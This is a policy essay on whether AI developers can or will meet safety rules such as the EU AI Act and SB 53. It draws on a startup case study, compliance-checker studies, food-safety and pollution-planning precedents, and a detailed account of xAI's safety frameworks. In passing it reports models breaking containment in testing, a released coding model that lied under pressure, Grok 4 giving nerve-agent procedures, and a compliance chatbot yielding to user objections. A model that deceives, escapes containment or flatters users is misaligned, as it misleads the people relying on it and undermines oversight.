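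Under the lower tier of duties, many developers published only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none, Euractiv reported. Fear of copyright lawsuits and of helping competitors seems a more likely reason than lack of capacity, since a developer usually knows where its data came from. Some of the missing summaries may also not be due yet, because providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

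Incapacity also doesn't explain the insufficient documents from OpenAI and Anthropic well, since the two companies had the highest-scoring frameworks in SaferAI's comparison and are among the best staffed. Their first answers may have been incomplete because they were still investigating, or because their lawyers were cautious. The incidents show that models can break containment at companies with detailed safety policies, but they happened during testing, so they are weak evidence of whether the companies' reports on released models are accurate.

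There is no public case of a covered developer that truly lacks evaluators. If one exists, the signs should appear in its model report, which describes the testers, their time with the model and their resources. The AI Office receives that report without redactions, except any required by national security laws, and must keep the trade secrets in it confidential.

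## What happens inside small AI companies that try to comply

The AI Office's files are confidential, so the closest published account of a company trying to comply with the AI Act comes from a much smaller firm with different duties. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) studied a startup that makes AI software for training and supporting industrial workers, with about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers was the company's AI governance officer. Papakyriakopoulos, a senior researcher with no ties to the company, reviewed the work every week.

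The company already held a certificate for ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages AI. Yet before the study, its AI governance existed mainly in the governance officer's head and in documents that colleagues rarely used. This decoupling was apparently unplanned. The certificate wasn't false, but it covers the organization's processes, whereas the AI Act sets requirements for each AI system, such as what the system must log.

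### Fourteen requirements and a 90-minute workshop

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos condensed the parts of the Act that matter most to developers into 14 requirements. Most came from the rules for high-risk systems, and they covered areas like risk management, data, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. The list left out duties that fall mainly on a company's leaders, such as allocating resources.

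In November 2025, three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner spent 90 minutes on the list, which was as much time as management would pay for. Small groups wrote down what the company already did about each requirement and what it could do next. The whole team then placed the ideas on a chart of impact against effort. An outside researcher helped run the session and took notes, and participants answered a survey before and after. The chief technology officer later agreed to a 12-month plan, and the first tasks went into the developers' ordinary work system.

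Some requirements matched what the team already wanted. The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the developers wanted such records because customers often described errors incompletely. The company already met other requirements. For example, its chatbot had a name, an icon and an opening message that made clear that users were dealing with AI.

The developers rated technical documentation, formal risk management and data governance as low impact and high effort, which put all three in the corner of the chart labeled "Money Pit". During the workshop, the developers had begun to ask who benefits from each requirement. They rated requirements highly if they help users or help developers do their jobs, and poorly if they mainly serve auditors and regulators.

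The team already looked for risks informally when they debugged and reviewed code, and they thought the Act's formal process would inform auditors rather than themselves. They said technical documentation had "negligible" value beyond compliance and worried about keeping it up to date. They also struggled to work out what the data governance rule required of the company, because it used other developers' models and trained none of its own.

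Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos argue that developers see requirements that serve outside checks as box-ticking and will treat them that way. That is plausible, but a document can be useful even if developers think little of it. An architecture diagram is useful if it helps an inspector understand the system, even if the engineers never open it again. The diagram would be compliance theater only if it were wrong or substituted for work that nobody had done.

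### What the company carried out in eight weeks

The study followed three actions for eight weeks. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos chose them to show different ways the law can relate to the team's own priorities, so the actions aren't a representative sample.

| Requirement | Staff time | What the company did | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | 32 hours | Installed software that traces each request to an AI model | Recording which person checked a result |
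| Telling users they are dealing with AI | 2 hours | Checked the chatbot, found it sufficient and filed a record | Nothing required |
| Technical documentation | 8 hours | Drew diagrams of the system at three levels of detail | Most of the required documentation |

The developers liked logging best of all the requirements, but other work still limited the time they could spend on it. Two developers ran into a technical problem on the first day. The chief technology officer gave them only one more day, because a longer delay might have made the company miss a delivery to an important customer. They finished, but the team had very little slack even though it had the skill and the will to comply.

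The diagrams took a quarter as long. The governance officer interviewed three developers and drew the diagrams with them, so the company had the skill. It also had a reason to stop there. The European Commission had not yet published the simplified documentation template that the Act promises small companies, so the company might have had to redo anything it wrote in the meantime.

Eight of the first steps the team planned for the 14 requirements were to write or update a document or diagram. For robustness, the team planned to document its existing measures first and run stress tests later. This order makes sense if a company has measures to describe, but a company with none could follow the same plan, write a vague page about robustness and never run the tests.

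The study covered one firm, which was a favorable case because it had certificates, a governance officer and managers who chose to prepare for high-risk rules that did not apply to its products. A company facing a deadline and a possible fine might take the work more seriously or just fill in a template. Jarvers had a professional stake in the workshop going well, and the participants signed surveys that a colleague would read. Some wrote that they now saw governance more favorably, but seven of the eight still agreed that it competed with product quality for limited time and resources. The company also needed no biologists or specialists in deceptive AI, so the study is better evidence about time and motivation than about missing expertise.

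### Training and support in 161 studies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. The studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, cover fairness, privacy, explainability, safety and related work. Most relied on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments.

More than 120 of the studies found that even the staff assigned to this work often lacked the training for it. Some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without knowing what the measures meant, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. Others tried to prevent sex discrimination by deleting the sex field from the data, which does little if the remaining fields reveal the same information. A reader who saw only "we tested the model with a standard fairness toolkit" would not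 notice either mistake.

In more than 120 studies, companies gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than building and releasing products. Responsible-AI teams were understaffed, and product schedules left them time for only superficial checks. Startups had more trouble getting support than large companies did. In several studies, practitioners feared that a lack of resources was turning their work into box-ticking.

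A few of the studies looked at finance, hiring and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply. Organizations there often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it, so the testing stayed improvised. This closely resembles how a safety mandate can produce paperwork without competent testing, although the harm here is discrimination, and the skills needed to test for it are easier to find than those needed to test for severe risks.

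Deng and colleagues warn that if regulators ignore capacity, compliance may turn into symbolic documentation that barely improves outcomes. They base the warning partly on Edelman's research into discrimination law and suggest only that something similar may already be happening in AI. They want rules to encourage or require companies to build capacity, for example through dedicated roles and continuing training.

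Their review also contains evidence that regulation can build capacity. Before about 2022, enthusiasts did much of the work on their own initiative. Later studies found specialist jobs, regular testing and, at some companies, performance targets for good documentation. Staff used existing and expected laws to argue for budgets, sometimes before any enforcement had begun. Public attention to AI grew over the same years, and interviews can't separate its effect from that of the law. Still, these changes are roughly what we should expect if companies with time and money hire in response to a coming rule.

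Most of the 161 studies concern older kinds of AI that classify or predict. Deng and colleagues leave frontier laboratories to future research. Many of the people interviewed also do this work for a living, so they have reason to say their teams need more staff.

### What a compliance checker can do for a firm without lawyers

A small company without a lawyer may start with a free compliance checker. The company answers questions about its AI system on a website or in a chatbot, and the checker shows which parts of the EU AI Act apply. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) found 45 such tools and examined 12. The most popular had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Nobody knows how many of those visitors ran small companies or acted on what they read.

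Tao and colleagues invented six cases, including a spam filter, a program that ranks job applicants and a provider of a general-purpose model. They entered each case into eight questionnaire-based checkers, which produced 48 reports. They examined which articles of the Act the tools covered and the wording of the reports. They did not calculate an accuracy rate, because the right legal answer can depend on details that a short case leaves out.

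The tools were best at sorting systems into legal categories. Ten of the 12 covered the rules on which systems are prohibited and which are high-risk. Only four or five covered each of the main duties for high-risk systems, such as data governance, record-keeping and cybersecurity. Nine could help a developer find out whether its general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk, but only six covered the extra duties this brings.

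On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedging word such as "may" or "likely". Some of this caution is proper, since a checker doesn't have all the facts. Of the 220 sentences in the reports with words like "must", "should" or "need", 168 gave no instruction that a user could carry out. Most of these named a legal duty, which is useful to know, but a startup that learns it must make its system robust still doesn't know how to test it.

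Tao and colleagues did find individual errors. One questionnaire classified a system as prohibited whenever the user selected real-time biometric identification, although the ban depends on who uses it and where. A chatbot wrongly classified one system as prohibited when using OpenAI's GPT-4o, but correctly classified it as high-risk when using GPT-5. In another conversation, the chatbot changed its answer after the user objected. None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. Honest users could gain false confidence, and others could reword their descriptions until they got the result they wanted.

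A compliance checker helps most when a developer doesn't know which duties it has. If the developer knows its duties but has nobody to carry them out, it gets little more than a professional-looking report to file.

### How machine-written text makes paper cheaper

Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simplifying software compliance* that few people have both the legal and the technical knowledge needed to write documentation for the AI Act. Small firms may therefore pay lawyers and engineers to learn about each other's field. Sovrano and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT could find the gaps in draft documentation by comparing its judgments with those of three legal experts. ChatGPT did badly, especially on long documents, but they tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

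Writing plausible documentation turned out to be easier. Companies publish almost no AI Act documentation, so Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, chosen partly for its low price, to generate test examples for *AIReg-Bench*. The model generated descriptions of fictional AI systems for uses such as credit scoring and exam proctoring. For each system, it then generated a way to meet or break one article of the Act, and an excerpt of technical documentation to match. Three people with legal training read each of the 120 excerpts and rated how likely it was to resemble what a large European company would give its assessor. The median rating was 4 out of 5.

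The same readers rated how likely each system was to comply with the law. None of the systems existed, yet 154 of the 360 ratings were a 4 or a 5, meaning that compliance was likely or very likely. The readers weren't wrong, because their task was to judge each system as described, but their ratings show that a good description is no evidence that anyone did the work. The excerpts were short, and the readers were lawyers, law graduates and law students. An engineer who could ask for test logs would have been much harder to satisfy.

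In the earlier model of the company's choice, a consultant charged 5 for a polished framework, and the penalty had to exceed 100 before an able company would choose real practice. If a language model supplies the same polish for 1, the penalty has to exceed 180. These numbers are invented, but cheaper polish raises the required penalty whatever numbers are used, as long as the regulator judges only the text.

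Regulators can use language models too. One set of estimates cited by Marino and colleagues puts a compliance assessment at up to two and a half days and €7,500 per system, so an office with few staff has good reason to automate the reading. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median compliance rating on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. But a company can run the same model on its own draft and revise until the score is high. Models could then score the document at both the company and the regulator without anyone having examined the AI system it describes.

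Being able to generate text quickly also helps honest companies. An engineer who has run a careful test can go back to testing while a model drafts the report. Software can also test the system itself. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) turns requirements of the AI Act into automated checks. On one chatbot, the automated audit took 18 hours of labor, compared with 72 for a manual audit, and found the same eight problems. The chatbot's existing documentation had flagged none of them.

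The documentation for a second system, which wrote marketing copy, correctly noted that the system generated content, but the content lacked the machine-readable mark the Act requires. Checking for a missing mark is far easier to automate than testing whether a model would help a novice make a weapon.

### Low value or low skill

Some of what these studies observed happened because people saw little value in the work. The startup's developers could help produce accurate diagrams in a day, but saw no reason to except the law. Deng and colleagues report that work on explaining AI decisions gained support at some companies once customers asked for it. Customer demand wouldn't have given those companies new skills, so their main obstacle had probably been low priority.

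Other cases seem to stem from a lack of skill. Some of the practitioners who struggled with fairness toolkits wanted to use them but couldn't tell one measure of bias from another. The startup's workshop is a milder example. It improved developers' attitudes but didn't make them experts on the law. One participant complained that the requirements "could mean everything and nothing".

Poor training and low priority often occur together. If more than 120 of 161 studies report poor training and more than 120 report low priority, at least 81 must report both. Low skill can also cause low priority, because engineers who can't interpret a test see little value in running it.

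Testing for severe risks is likely to suffer from both low motivation and a lack of expertise. The startup's developers valued requirements that helped their users or themselves. A dangerous-capability evaluation mostly protects strangers and takes a great deal of effort, so they would probably put it in the "Money Pit". Even if a workshop persuaded the staff of the forty-engineer company that the evaluation mattered, the company would still have no biologist to run it.

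## Safety plans required of inexpert firms in other industries

Governments required firms to write their own safety plans long before anyone asked AI developers to, and many of those firms had nobody qualified to do it. In Europe, butchers with two or three employees had to analyze the hazards in their shops. In the United States, factories in 14 states had to plan how to reduce the risks from their toxic chemicals. Some of these rules produced little more than paperwork, while others measurably reduced pollution.

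### When a regulator should ask for a plan

These rules are examples of management-based regulation, which requires a firm to analyze its own risks and to write and follow a plan, instead of prescribing a technology or a result. California's SB 53 and the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice take the same approach.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares requiring firms to plan with two older kinds of rule. The first tells firms which equipment or method to use, which works well if firms are alike and their technology is stable. The second sets a result, such as a limit on emissions, which works well if officials can measure that result cheaply. If firms vary widely and results are hard to measure, requiring a plan may be the best option left. Food processing meets both conditions because inspectors can't see or smell most germs, laboratory results may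 arrive after the meat has shipped, and juice makers differ in their ingredients, methods and buildings.

The case for making firms plan assumes, as Coglianese and Lazer state, that a firm can usually work out how to reduce its risks more easily than the government can. That is plausible for a plant manager who knows which valves tend to stick. But if a firm's staff don't understand the hazard, requiring them to write their own plan gives the job to the wrong people.

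A firm that does understand its hazards may still prefer not to look for them. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, planning has a 10% chance of revealing a change that would save the firm $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning reveals a problem that the regulator will make the firm fix for $2 million, the firm expects to lose $100,000 even before paying for the planning, so it is better off not looking. The chief executive who stopped searching for a biologist faced a similar calculation.

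The regulator's job therefore depends on how far safety serves the firm's own interest. If good plans tend to save money, officials may only need to make sure that firms plan, because firms will carry out the plans for their own benefit. If safety costs more than it saves, which Coglianese and Lazer think is probably the most common case, officials must check both the planning and what the firm does afterward. They also need enough expertise to tell whether a plan fits the firm's data.

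### Hazard analysis in small food shops

In the food industry, this kind of rule reached some of the least expert firms. The standard system is called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A business works out what could make its food unsafe, finds the steps where it can control those hazards, and monitors those steps. The Pillsbury Company developed HACCP in the 1960s to keep astronauts' food safe. A 2004 EU regulation requires procedures based on it in every food business except primary producers such as farms, so even a bakery with two employees is covered.

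The regulation allows small businesses some flexibility, but many still struggled. The European Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority, the EU's scientific adviser on food risks, for a method that suited these businesses. The authority's response, *Hazard analysis approaches for certain small retail establishments* (Ricci, Chemaly and colleagues, 2017), begins with a review of what had gone wrong.

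Much of the difficulty small food businesses had with HACCP, a food safety system, came from a lack of capacity. A small shop may be unable to spare an employee for a three-day course, and trained employees often leave. Consultants are expensive, and shop owners received conflicting advice from consultants, inspectors and trade organizations. One study found that, among companies with fewer than 50 staff, the smaller the company, the less likely it was to have put HACCP into effect.

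Owners also had little motivation. They generally believed their food was already safe, and few European countries prosecuted many offenders. Supermarkets audit the large manufacturers that supply them, but a butcher's customers don't ask to see his hazard analysis. An owner who checks the counter every morning may also see little point in documenting the check. Ricci and colleagues warn that in extreme cases a plan may become a "tick-the-box" exercise.

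Their solution removes the parts of the analysis that require the most expertise:

| Task | Usual method | Simplified method |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the business | Detailed account of the activities at each stage | Flow diagram of the stages |
| Identify hazards | Describe each specific hazard | Note whether a biological, chemical or physical hazard or an allergen may occur |
| Rank hazards | Rank them to decide which need special controls | No ranking |
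| Choose controls | Special controls for the highest-ranked hazards, basic hygiene for the rest | Choose from 13 standard programs, such as cleaning, pest control and temperature control |
| Keep records | Records of monitoring and checks | Records only where there is a measurable limit |

A butcher using the simplified method finds "chilled storage" on the diagram and sees that a biological hazard may occur there. He doesn't need to know which bacteria grow at which temperature. The table lists temperature control as the required measure, so he reads the thermometer, compares it with the limit and writes the number down. He must also keep his cutting surfaces clean, but he can check those by eye and needn't record the result.

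This is possible because the experts had already studied five kinds of shop (butchers, groceries, bakeries, fish shops and ice cream shops) and concluded that standard hygiene measures could control all the hazards in them. Ranking the hazards would therefore not change what the owner has to do. Other businesses and customers deal with some of the hazards. If beef arrives with *Salmonella* on it, the butcher can't remove the bacteria, but he can keep the beef cold and away from cooked food, and cooking will later kill the bacteria.

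Ricci and colleagues describe their method as equally effective, but they base this on published research and expert discussion, not a trial in shops. A butcher could file the completed table and still leave his refrigerator too warm, which would be isomorphic mimicry. But an inspector with a thermometer could discover that in a minute, whereas spotting a bad hazard ranking takes an expert.

#### Certificates, coaching and incomplete plans

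Certification does not guarantee that a food safety system works. Trafialek and Kolanowski (2017), in *Implementation and functioning of HACCP principles in certified and non-certified food businesses*, audited 40 businesses in Poland, half of which held private certificates. Their 134 questions covered whether a business had set up each part of HACCP and whether that part worked in practice. Certified businesses did better on both counts, but in every group, certified or not, functioning scored much lower than formal implementation.

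The auditors found this decoupling by examining more than the certificates. They call the study preliminary because the sample was small, and say further research must explain why the systems often only partly worked. The businesses may have lacked skill, time or interest.

*Factors Constraining the Implementation of Hazard Analysis* (Dawkins, 2015), a doctoral thesis on small and medium-sized food businesses in the London borough of Camden, found that both a limited capacity to understand HACCP and an unwillingness to adopt such an unfamiliar idea held businesses back. Lack of practical guidance ranked first among the obstacles, and the feeling that hazard analysis was a waste of time ranked eleventh. This suggests that incapacity was the main reason, although owners who are breaking the law may find it easier to call the rules confusing than to call them pointless.

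More businesses implemented a food safety system when the local authority gave them practical help, including coaching. The coaching focused more on carrying out the controls than on the analysis behind them. Dawkins and the European experts thus arrived at much the same remedy, asking shops for less analysis and concentrating on what their staff do.

American meat and poultry plants also had trouble with hazard analysis. Coglianese and Lazer report that the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations of the HACCP rules in 44. In 42 of these plants, the analysis was incomplete. Yet after the rules took effect, *Salmonella* became about 10% to 60% less common in the meat the department sampled, depending on the product.

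One explanation is that plants could clean and chill their products better without a complete analysis. Another is that the department also set limits for *Salmonella* and tested for it, so plants had a reason to reduce contamination whatever their plans contained. The figures only compare contamination before and after the rules, and Coglianese and Lazer warn that other changes may have contributed. Still, the figures suggest that food can become safer even when plans are incomplete, at least where the remedies are well known and officials test the product.

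### Factories that had to plan for less pollution

The strongest evidence that mandatory planning can work comes from toxic chemical regulation. During the 1990s, 14 US states adopted rules that required factories to review their production processes and set their own goals and procedures for reducing risk. The rules did not specify how large the reductions had to be or which equipment to install.

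Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used this variation between states to estimate the effect of the rules. She followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time and compared changes at plants covered by the rules with changes at plants elsewhere. This avoids crediting the rules with improvements that were happening nationwide. If, hypothetically, releases fell by 25% at plants that had to plan and by 15% at similar plants that didn't, the estimated effect of the rules would be a reduction of 10 percentage points.

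Bennear found that plants subject to the rules had larger decreases in the total pounds of toxic chemicals they released. They were also more likely to practice source reduction, which means producing less pollution in the first place, for example by changing a raw material. This second result suggests that the factories changed how they operated, as we should expect if managers used the planning to find improvements.

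In *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, Bui and Kapon (2011) followed nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years and estimated that state pollution-prevention programs cut the average plant's annual toxic releases by 11% to 15%. The estimate covers more than planning rules, because the programs also included technical advice, training, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for not reporting.

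Bennear's result should be treated with caution because states that adopted planning rules may have differed from other states in ways that would have reduced pollution anyway. Massachusetts, for example, partly credits its planning law for an 87% fall in toxic emissions during the 1990s, but Coglianese and Lazer note that many New England states without comparable programs also did better than the national average. Following the same plants over time removes fixed differences between states, but not differences in their pollution trends.

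The data also come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of releases that plants report themselves. A plant could improve its figures by underreporting, which would itself be compliance theater. But plants in states without planning rules reported to the same database, so underreporting would explain the result only if the rules increased it. Bennear also examined whether plants covered by the rules reported fewer chemicals.

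The Massachusetts law required companies to write a plan but not to carry it out. Plans were confidential, so neighbors and journalists couldn't pressure a company that ignored its own. Even so, about 80% of the facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they found through planning. A state-authorized planner had to certify each plan, so someone with relevant training looked at it even if the company employed no such person.

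In broader assessments, Coglianese and Lazer consider such rules a promising way to deal with problems that ordinary regulation fails to solve, while Coglianese and Nash are somewhat less optimistic. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, a synthesis of a Harvard conference, Coglianese and Nash agree that the rules can reduce pollution but doubt that the results are large or reliable enough for the rules to be society's main approach to environmental protection.

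### What separated success from failure

No study here compares food shops with chemical users directly, so the reasons for their different results are partly inferred. The most obvious difference is in the skills firms already had. A factory that handles large quantities of toxic chemicals usually needs people who understand its production process just to stay in business. Under a planning rule, those people have to answer a new question about a process they already understand. A fishmonger can run a good shop for 30 years without knowing how to rank microbiological hazards, so the same kind of rule requires him to learn a new field.

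Measurable results also helped. A plant manager can count the pounds of solvent her plant buys, uses and releases, and see within a year whether a change has worked. Officials can use these figures too. Bui and Kapon found that plants reduced their releases in response to filing fees and penalties for not reporting, but only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. But the theory recommends management-based regulation mainly where results are hard to measure. The evidence of success is strongest where results could be measured, partly because researchers can't demonstrate success without measuring it.

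Many of the remedies were familiar as well. A factory could replace a toxic cleaner with a safer one or fix a wasteful step, and a food shop could wash surfaces and keep food cold. Some of the factory changes also save money, which may be why so many Massachusetts companies carried out their plans although the law didn't require them to.

The evidence on whether helping firms works is mixed. Coaching worked in Camden, and Bui and Kapon found that technical assistance reduced releases of chemicals that other rules did not cover. They also found that useful information spread mainly between plants in the same industry, so helping one plant may benefit others. But *The effect of compliance assistance on pollution discharges* (2026) reports a "precise zero effect" from a program that gave compliance assistance to hundreds of water polluters in Ohio. State and federal agencies initially judged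 that program a success.

The Ohio study notes that its result does not prove that help never works. We would expect the same result if polluters already knew what the law required and broke it for other reasons, or if the help was too slight to matter. The result also shows why the number of firms helped is not good evidence of success. The study is more convincing than the agencies' first impression because it used the timing of the rollout to separate the program's effect from other changes, and because the researchers registered their analysis in advance.

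### How far the conditions hold for AI developers

In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum argue for management-based regulation of AI. They compare fixed rules to a guardrail, which keeps traffic on a known road, and say that AI has too many uses and changes too fast for officials to know where to put the rail. They compare management-based regulation to a leash, which allows more movement but requires someone to hold it. Under their proposal, companies would document what their systems are for, look for possible failures and harms, take steps to reduce them, and keep checking after release. Regulators could also require adversarial testing and, for riskier systems, more frequent monitoring or official approval of plans.

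They see a place for fixed rules when a risk is well defined. If a user asks a chatbot how to harm himself, for example, a regulator might require a particular response, such as information about a crisis line. They also cite Bennear's study and the food safety rules as evidence that mandatory planning can reduce risk, though they accept that success is never guaranteed.

Their argument about variety is strong for AI as a whole, which ranges from cancer screening to film recommendations. It is weaker for the most advanced general-purpose models, because few developers make them, the models resemble one another, and the EU's Code requires every signatory to examine the same four risks. Experts could do some of the analysis once for all these developers, as they did for Europe's butchers. But the models change quickly, and Coglianese and Lazer count rapid change as another reason not to prescribe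 a technology.

The assumption that firms know more than the government is only partly true. A developer knows its own model's training and design better than any official, but government scientists may know more about biological weapons, including facts they can't share. The forty-engineer company has expertise like the factory's when it looks for software faults in its product, but it is as inexpert as the fishmonger when it has to judge whether the product could help someone grow a pathogen. The largest laboratories have hired people who can do both, so they have less to learn to comply with a planning rule.

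Severe risks from AI are hard to measure, which is a reason to require plans but also makes it harder to know whether the plans work. A developer has no measure equivalent to pounds of solvent. It can count how many attacks get past its safeguards, but the count depends on the attackers' skill, and a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about a risk that was small to begin with. Officials who can't measure the result will be tempted to judge the plan by its completeness, which in the American meat plants was a poor guide to whether contamination was falling.

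Experts know enough about parts of model security to write a simple table of instructions, such as limiting who can access the weights and keeping a log. They could not do the same for loss of control, because it has no proven safeguards. Simplifying the duty for that risk would give developers something easy to complete without making the model safe.

Developers have a commercial reason to protect their weights, which are an expensive asset, but little commercial reason to run a test that could delay a launch. Coglianese and Lazer say officials must check both the plan and its execution when a firm's own interests give it little reason to act. The California and EU rules require developers to carry out their plans, unlike the Massachusetts law.

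Coglianese and Crum recognize that companies may go through the motions, and they call for audits by regulators or other outsiders. They worry mainly about whether companies will take the duty seriously, rather than whether companies have people who can perform it. An audit reveals a lack of expertise only if the auditor has that expertise. American meat inspectors were present in every plant they regulated, but most could check only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said it could take up to five more years to review all the plans.

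Early advice might do more for an inexpert firm than a later audit. Coglianese and Lazer suggest that officials who approve plans in advance can act partly as consultants, since they learn from every plan they read. Canada approved fish processors' plans in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration, which had less money for the work, inspected fish processors about once a year. In about half of those visits, the production line the inspectors had chosen to examine wasn't running, so they could only read the paperwork.

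## Telling a developer that cannot comply from one that will not

An inspector who sees only paperwork can't tell a company that lacks evaluators from one that would rather not use them, and so can't tell which needs help and which should be fined. Suppose the forty-engineer company has a rival with three biologists who could run an uplift trial. The trial would delay the rival's launch by two months, so management has the biologists work on a drug-discovery product instead. The rival's lawyer uses the same template as the first company and publishes almost the same framework.

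Suppose a regulator thinks a developer is equally likely to be unable or unwilling to comply, and expects nine in ten developers of either kind to publish a thin framework. Reading a thin framework leaves her estimate that the developer is unwilling at 50%. She learns more from things that unable and unwilling developers do at different rates. If eight in ten unwilling developers fail to name an executive responsible for AI risk, but only three in ten unable ones do, a missing name raises her estimate to 73%. These rates are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

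### Four tests

Some provisions take no scarce expertise, such as naming an executive responsible for AI risk, protecting employees who report problems, or listing what has changed since the last version of a framework. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), for example, has a change log as an appendix. If a company leaves out these provisions as well as the difficult ones, a shortage of specialists can't be the whole explanation. Their presence is less informative, because a company that wanted to look good with little effort would start with them. This test also works badly for very small companies, where an independent risk officer may be a large expense.

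One test is to lend a developer two evaluators for a month. An unable developer should start testing, while an unwilling one may leave them idle. Help with writing is a weaker test. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a free template that any company may copy, so using it shows only that a company can fill in a template. If a company's practice changes within days of bad publicity, it probably already had the staff to comply. Slow improvement is ambiguous, because pressure can also make a company hire.

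A company that advertises its model's cybersecurity skills, as Mistral did, can probably test those skills for safety. But a company can build an excellent chatbot without having anyone on staff who can judge a laboratory protocol.

When a company withdraws a commitment, an official would need to know what the company did before the change and what reason it gave. A company that ran a test for a year and then stopped can't easily claim that it never knew how, but it may have lost the employees who ran the test or learned that the test was useless. If the company never carried out the commitment, withdrawing it may be an admission that it couldn't.

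### xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. It published a draft framework the following February (xAI, 2025) and promised an update within three months. The update took six months (xAI, 2025). xAI revised the framework in December to comply with California's SB 53 (xAI, 2025) and replaced it in June 2026 with a version that follows the EU Code's terms (xAI, 2026).

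| Version | Numerical limits | Outside testing of safeguards | Shutting down a system that makes catastrophe more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Examples for six tests of dangerous capabilities and two of honesty and goals | "Will" | "Would" |
| August 2025 | Two: answering under 5% of restricted biology and chemistry questions, and lying under 50% of the time on an honesty test | No promise | "May" |
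| December 2025 | The same two | No promise | "May" |
| June 2026 | None | No promise | "May" |

The capability thresholds that xAI dropped in August 2025 were only placeholders in a draft. The draft put the limit on a virology test at "X% (e.g. 15%)" and left the real figure for later. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on that test. The draft also covered only models that were not yet in development, so read literally it didn't cover Grok 4, which xAI says began training in about September 2024. So xAI abandoned a plan to set thresholds, which is less serious than withdrawing thresholds it had adopted.

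xAI may have had a motive. According to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Grok 4 scored well above the draft's example limits for cyberattack skills. But AI Lab Watch also acknowledges that xAI may have decided those tests could no longer show that a model was safe. For biology, xAI had come to rely on blocking dangerous answers, which makes a limit on the model's knowledge less important.

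#### What xAI could do quickly

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the report in which developers usually describe their safety tests (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Safety researchers at rival companies objected publicly, including Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who called the release "reckless" (Futurism, *Ring The Alarm*). xAI published a model card on August 20.

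The card described filters against chemical and biological weapons. About a week later, AI Lab Watch found that Grok 4 still complied with a plain request for procedures to make sarin, a nerve agent. Within another week or so, it stopped complying. xAI evidently had engineers who could block a direct question, but it had not required this before release. Blocking a determined attacker is much harder, and xAI did not report trying to break its own filters.

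xAI's honesty test provides clearer evidence. The test, called MASK, asks a model the same thing twice, once neutrally and once under pressure to lie. In one example, the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model's answer contradicts what it says when asked neutrally, it has lied. In August 2025 xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied half the time or more. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. No missing skill explains this release, because xAI had both the limit and the score.

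#### Where xAI needed help

Some of the evidence suggests that xAI lacked capacity. It worked with several outside organizations, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, to identify the steps toward a biological or chemical weapon at which Grok should refuse to help. It also built the set of restricted questions with SecureBio. For cyberattacks, xAI wrote that it was still looking for comparable steps and was relying on basic refusals in the meantime. Its framework was most specific where outside experts had helped, as we would expect if part of what xAI lacked was expertise.

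The UK AI Security Institute had also tested Grok 4, so xAI could get skilled evaluators to examine its model. The first version of the model card reported this testing, but AI Lab Watch noticed that xAI removed the institute's name and findings a day or two later without announcing the change. The reason for the removal is unknown.

Legal pressure had mixed effects on xAI's safety frameworks. The December framework adopted California's definition of catastrophe and added periodic audits, but otherwise changed little. The June 2026 framework covers all four risks in the EU's Code and lists human uplift studies among the methods xAI's evaluations "may include". It refers to risk tiers without defining them and has only two sentences on governance.

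Yet xAI's reports on individual models improved. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a refusal test with several thousand harmful requests in six languages. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, published under the company's newer name, is about 40 pages long and includes results for weapons-related refusals and a revised version of MASK. A company that can report these scores can also set limits for them. xAI may have dropped its limits because it thought them arbitrary, or because California can fine a developer that breaks its own framework.

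#### What xAI chose to staff

Jimmy Ba, the cofounder who led xAI's research and safety efforts, left in February 2026, according to Nolan's *X-odus* (2026). Musk then reorganized the company into four areas: the chatbot, coding, video and a software business run by AI agents (Bloomberg, *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart*, 2026). He told employees that "what matters is velocity and acceleration."

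Former xAI employees describe a lack of will. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that one said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk saw safety measures as censorship. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, an engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. These are accusations, some of them anonymous. But if Kim's account is true, xAI reduced its own capacity for safety work by firing him.

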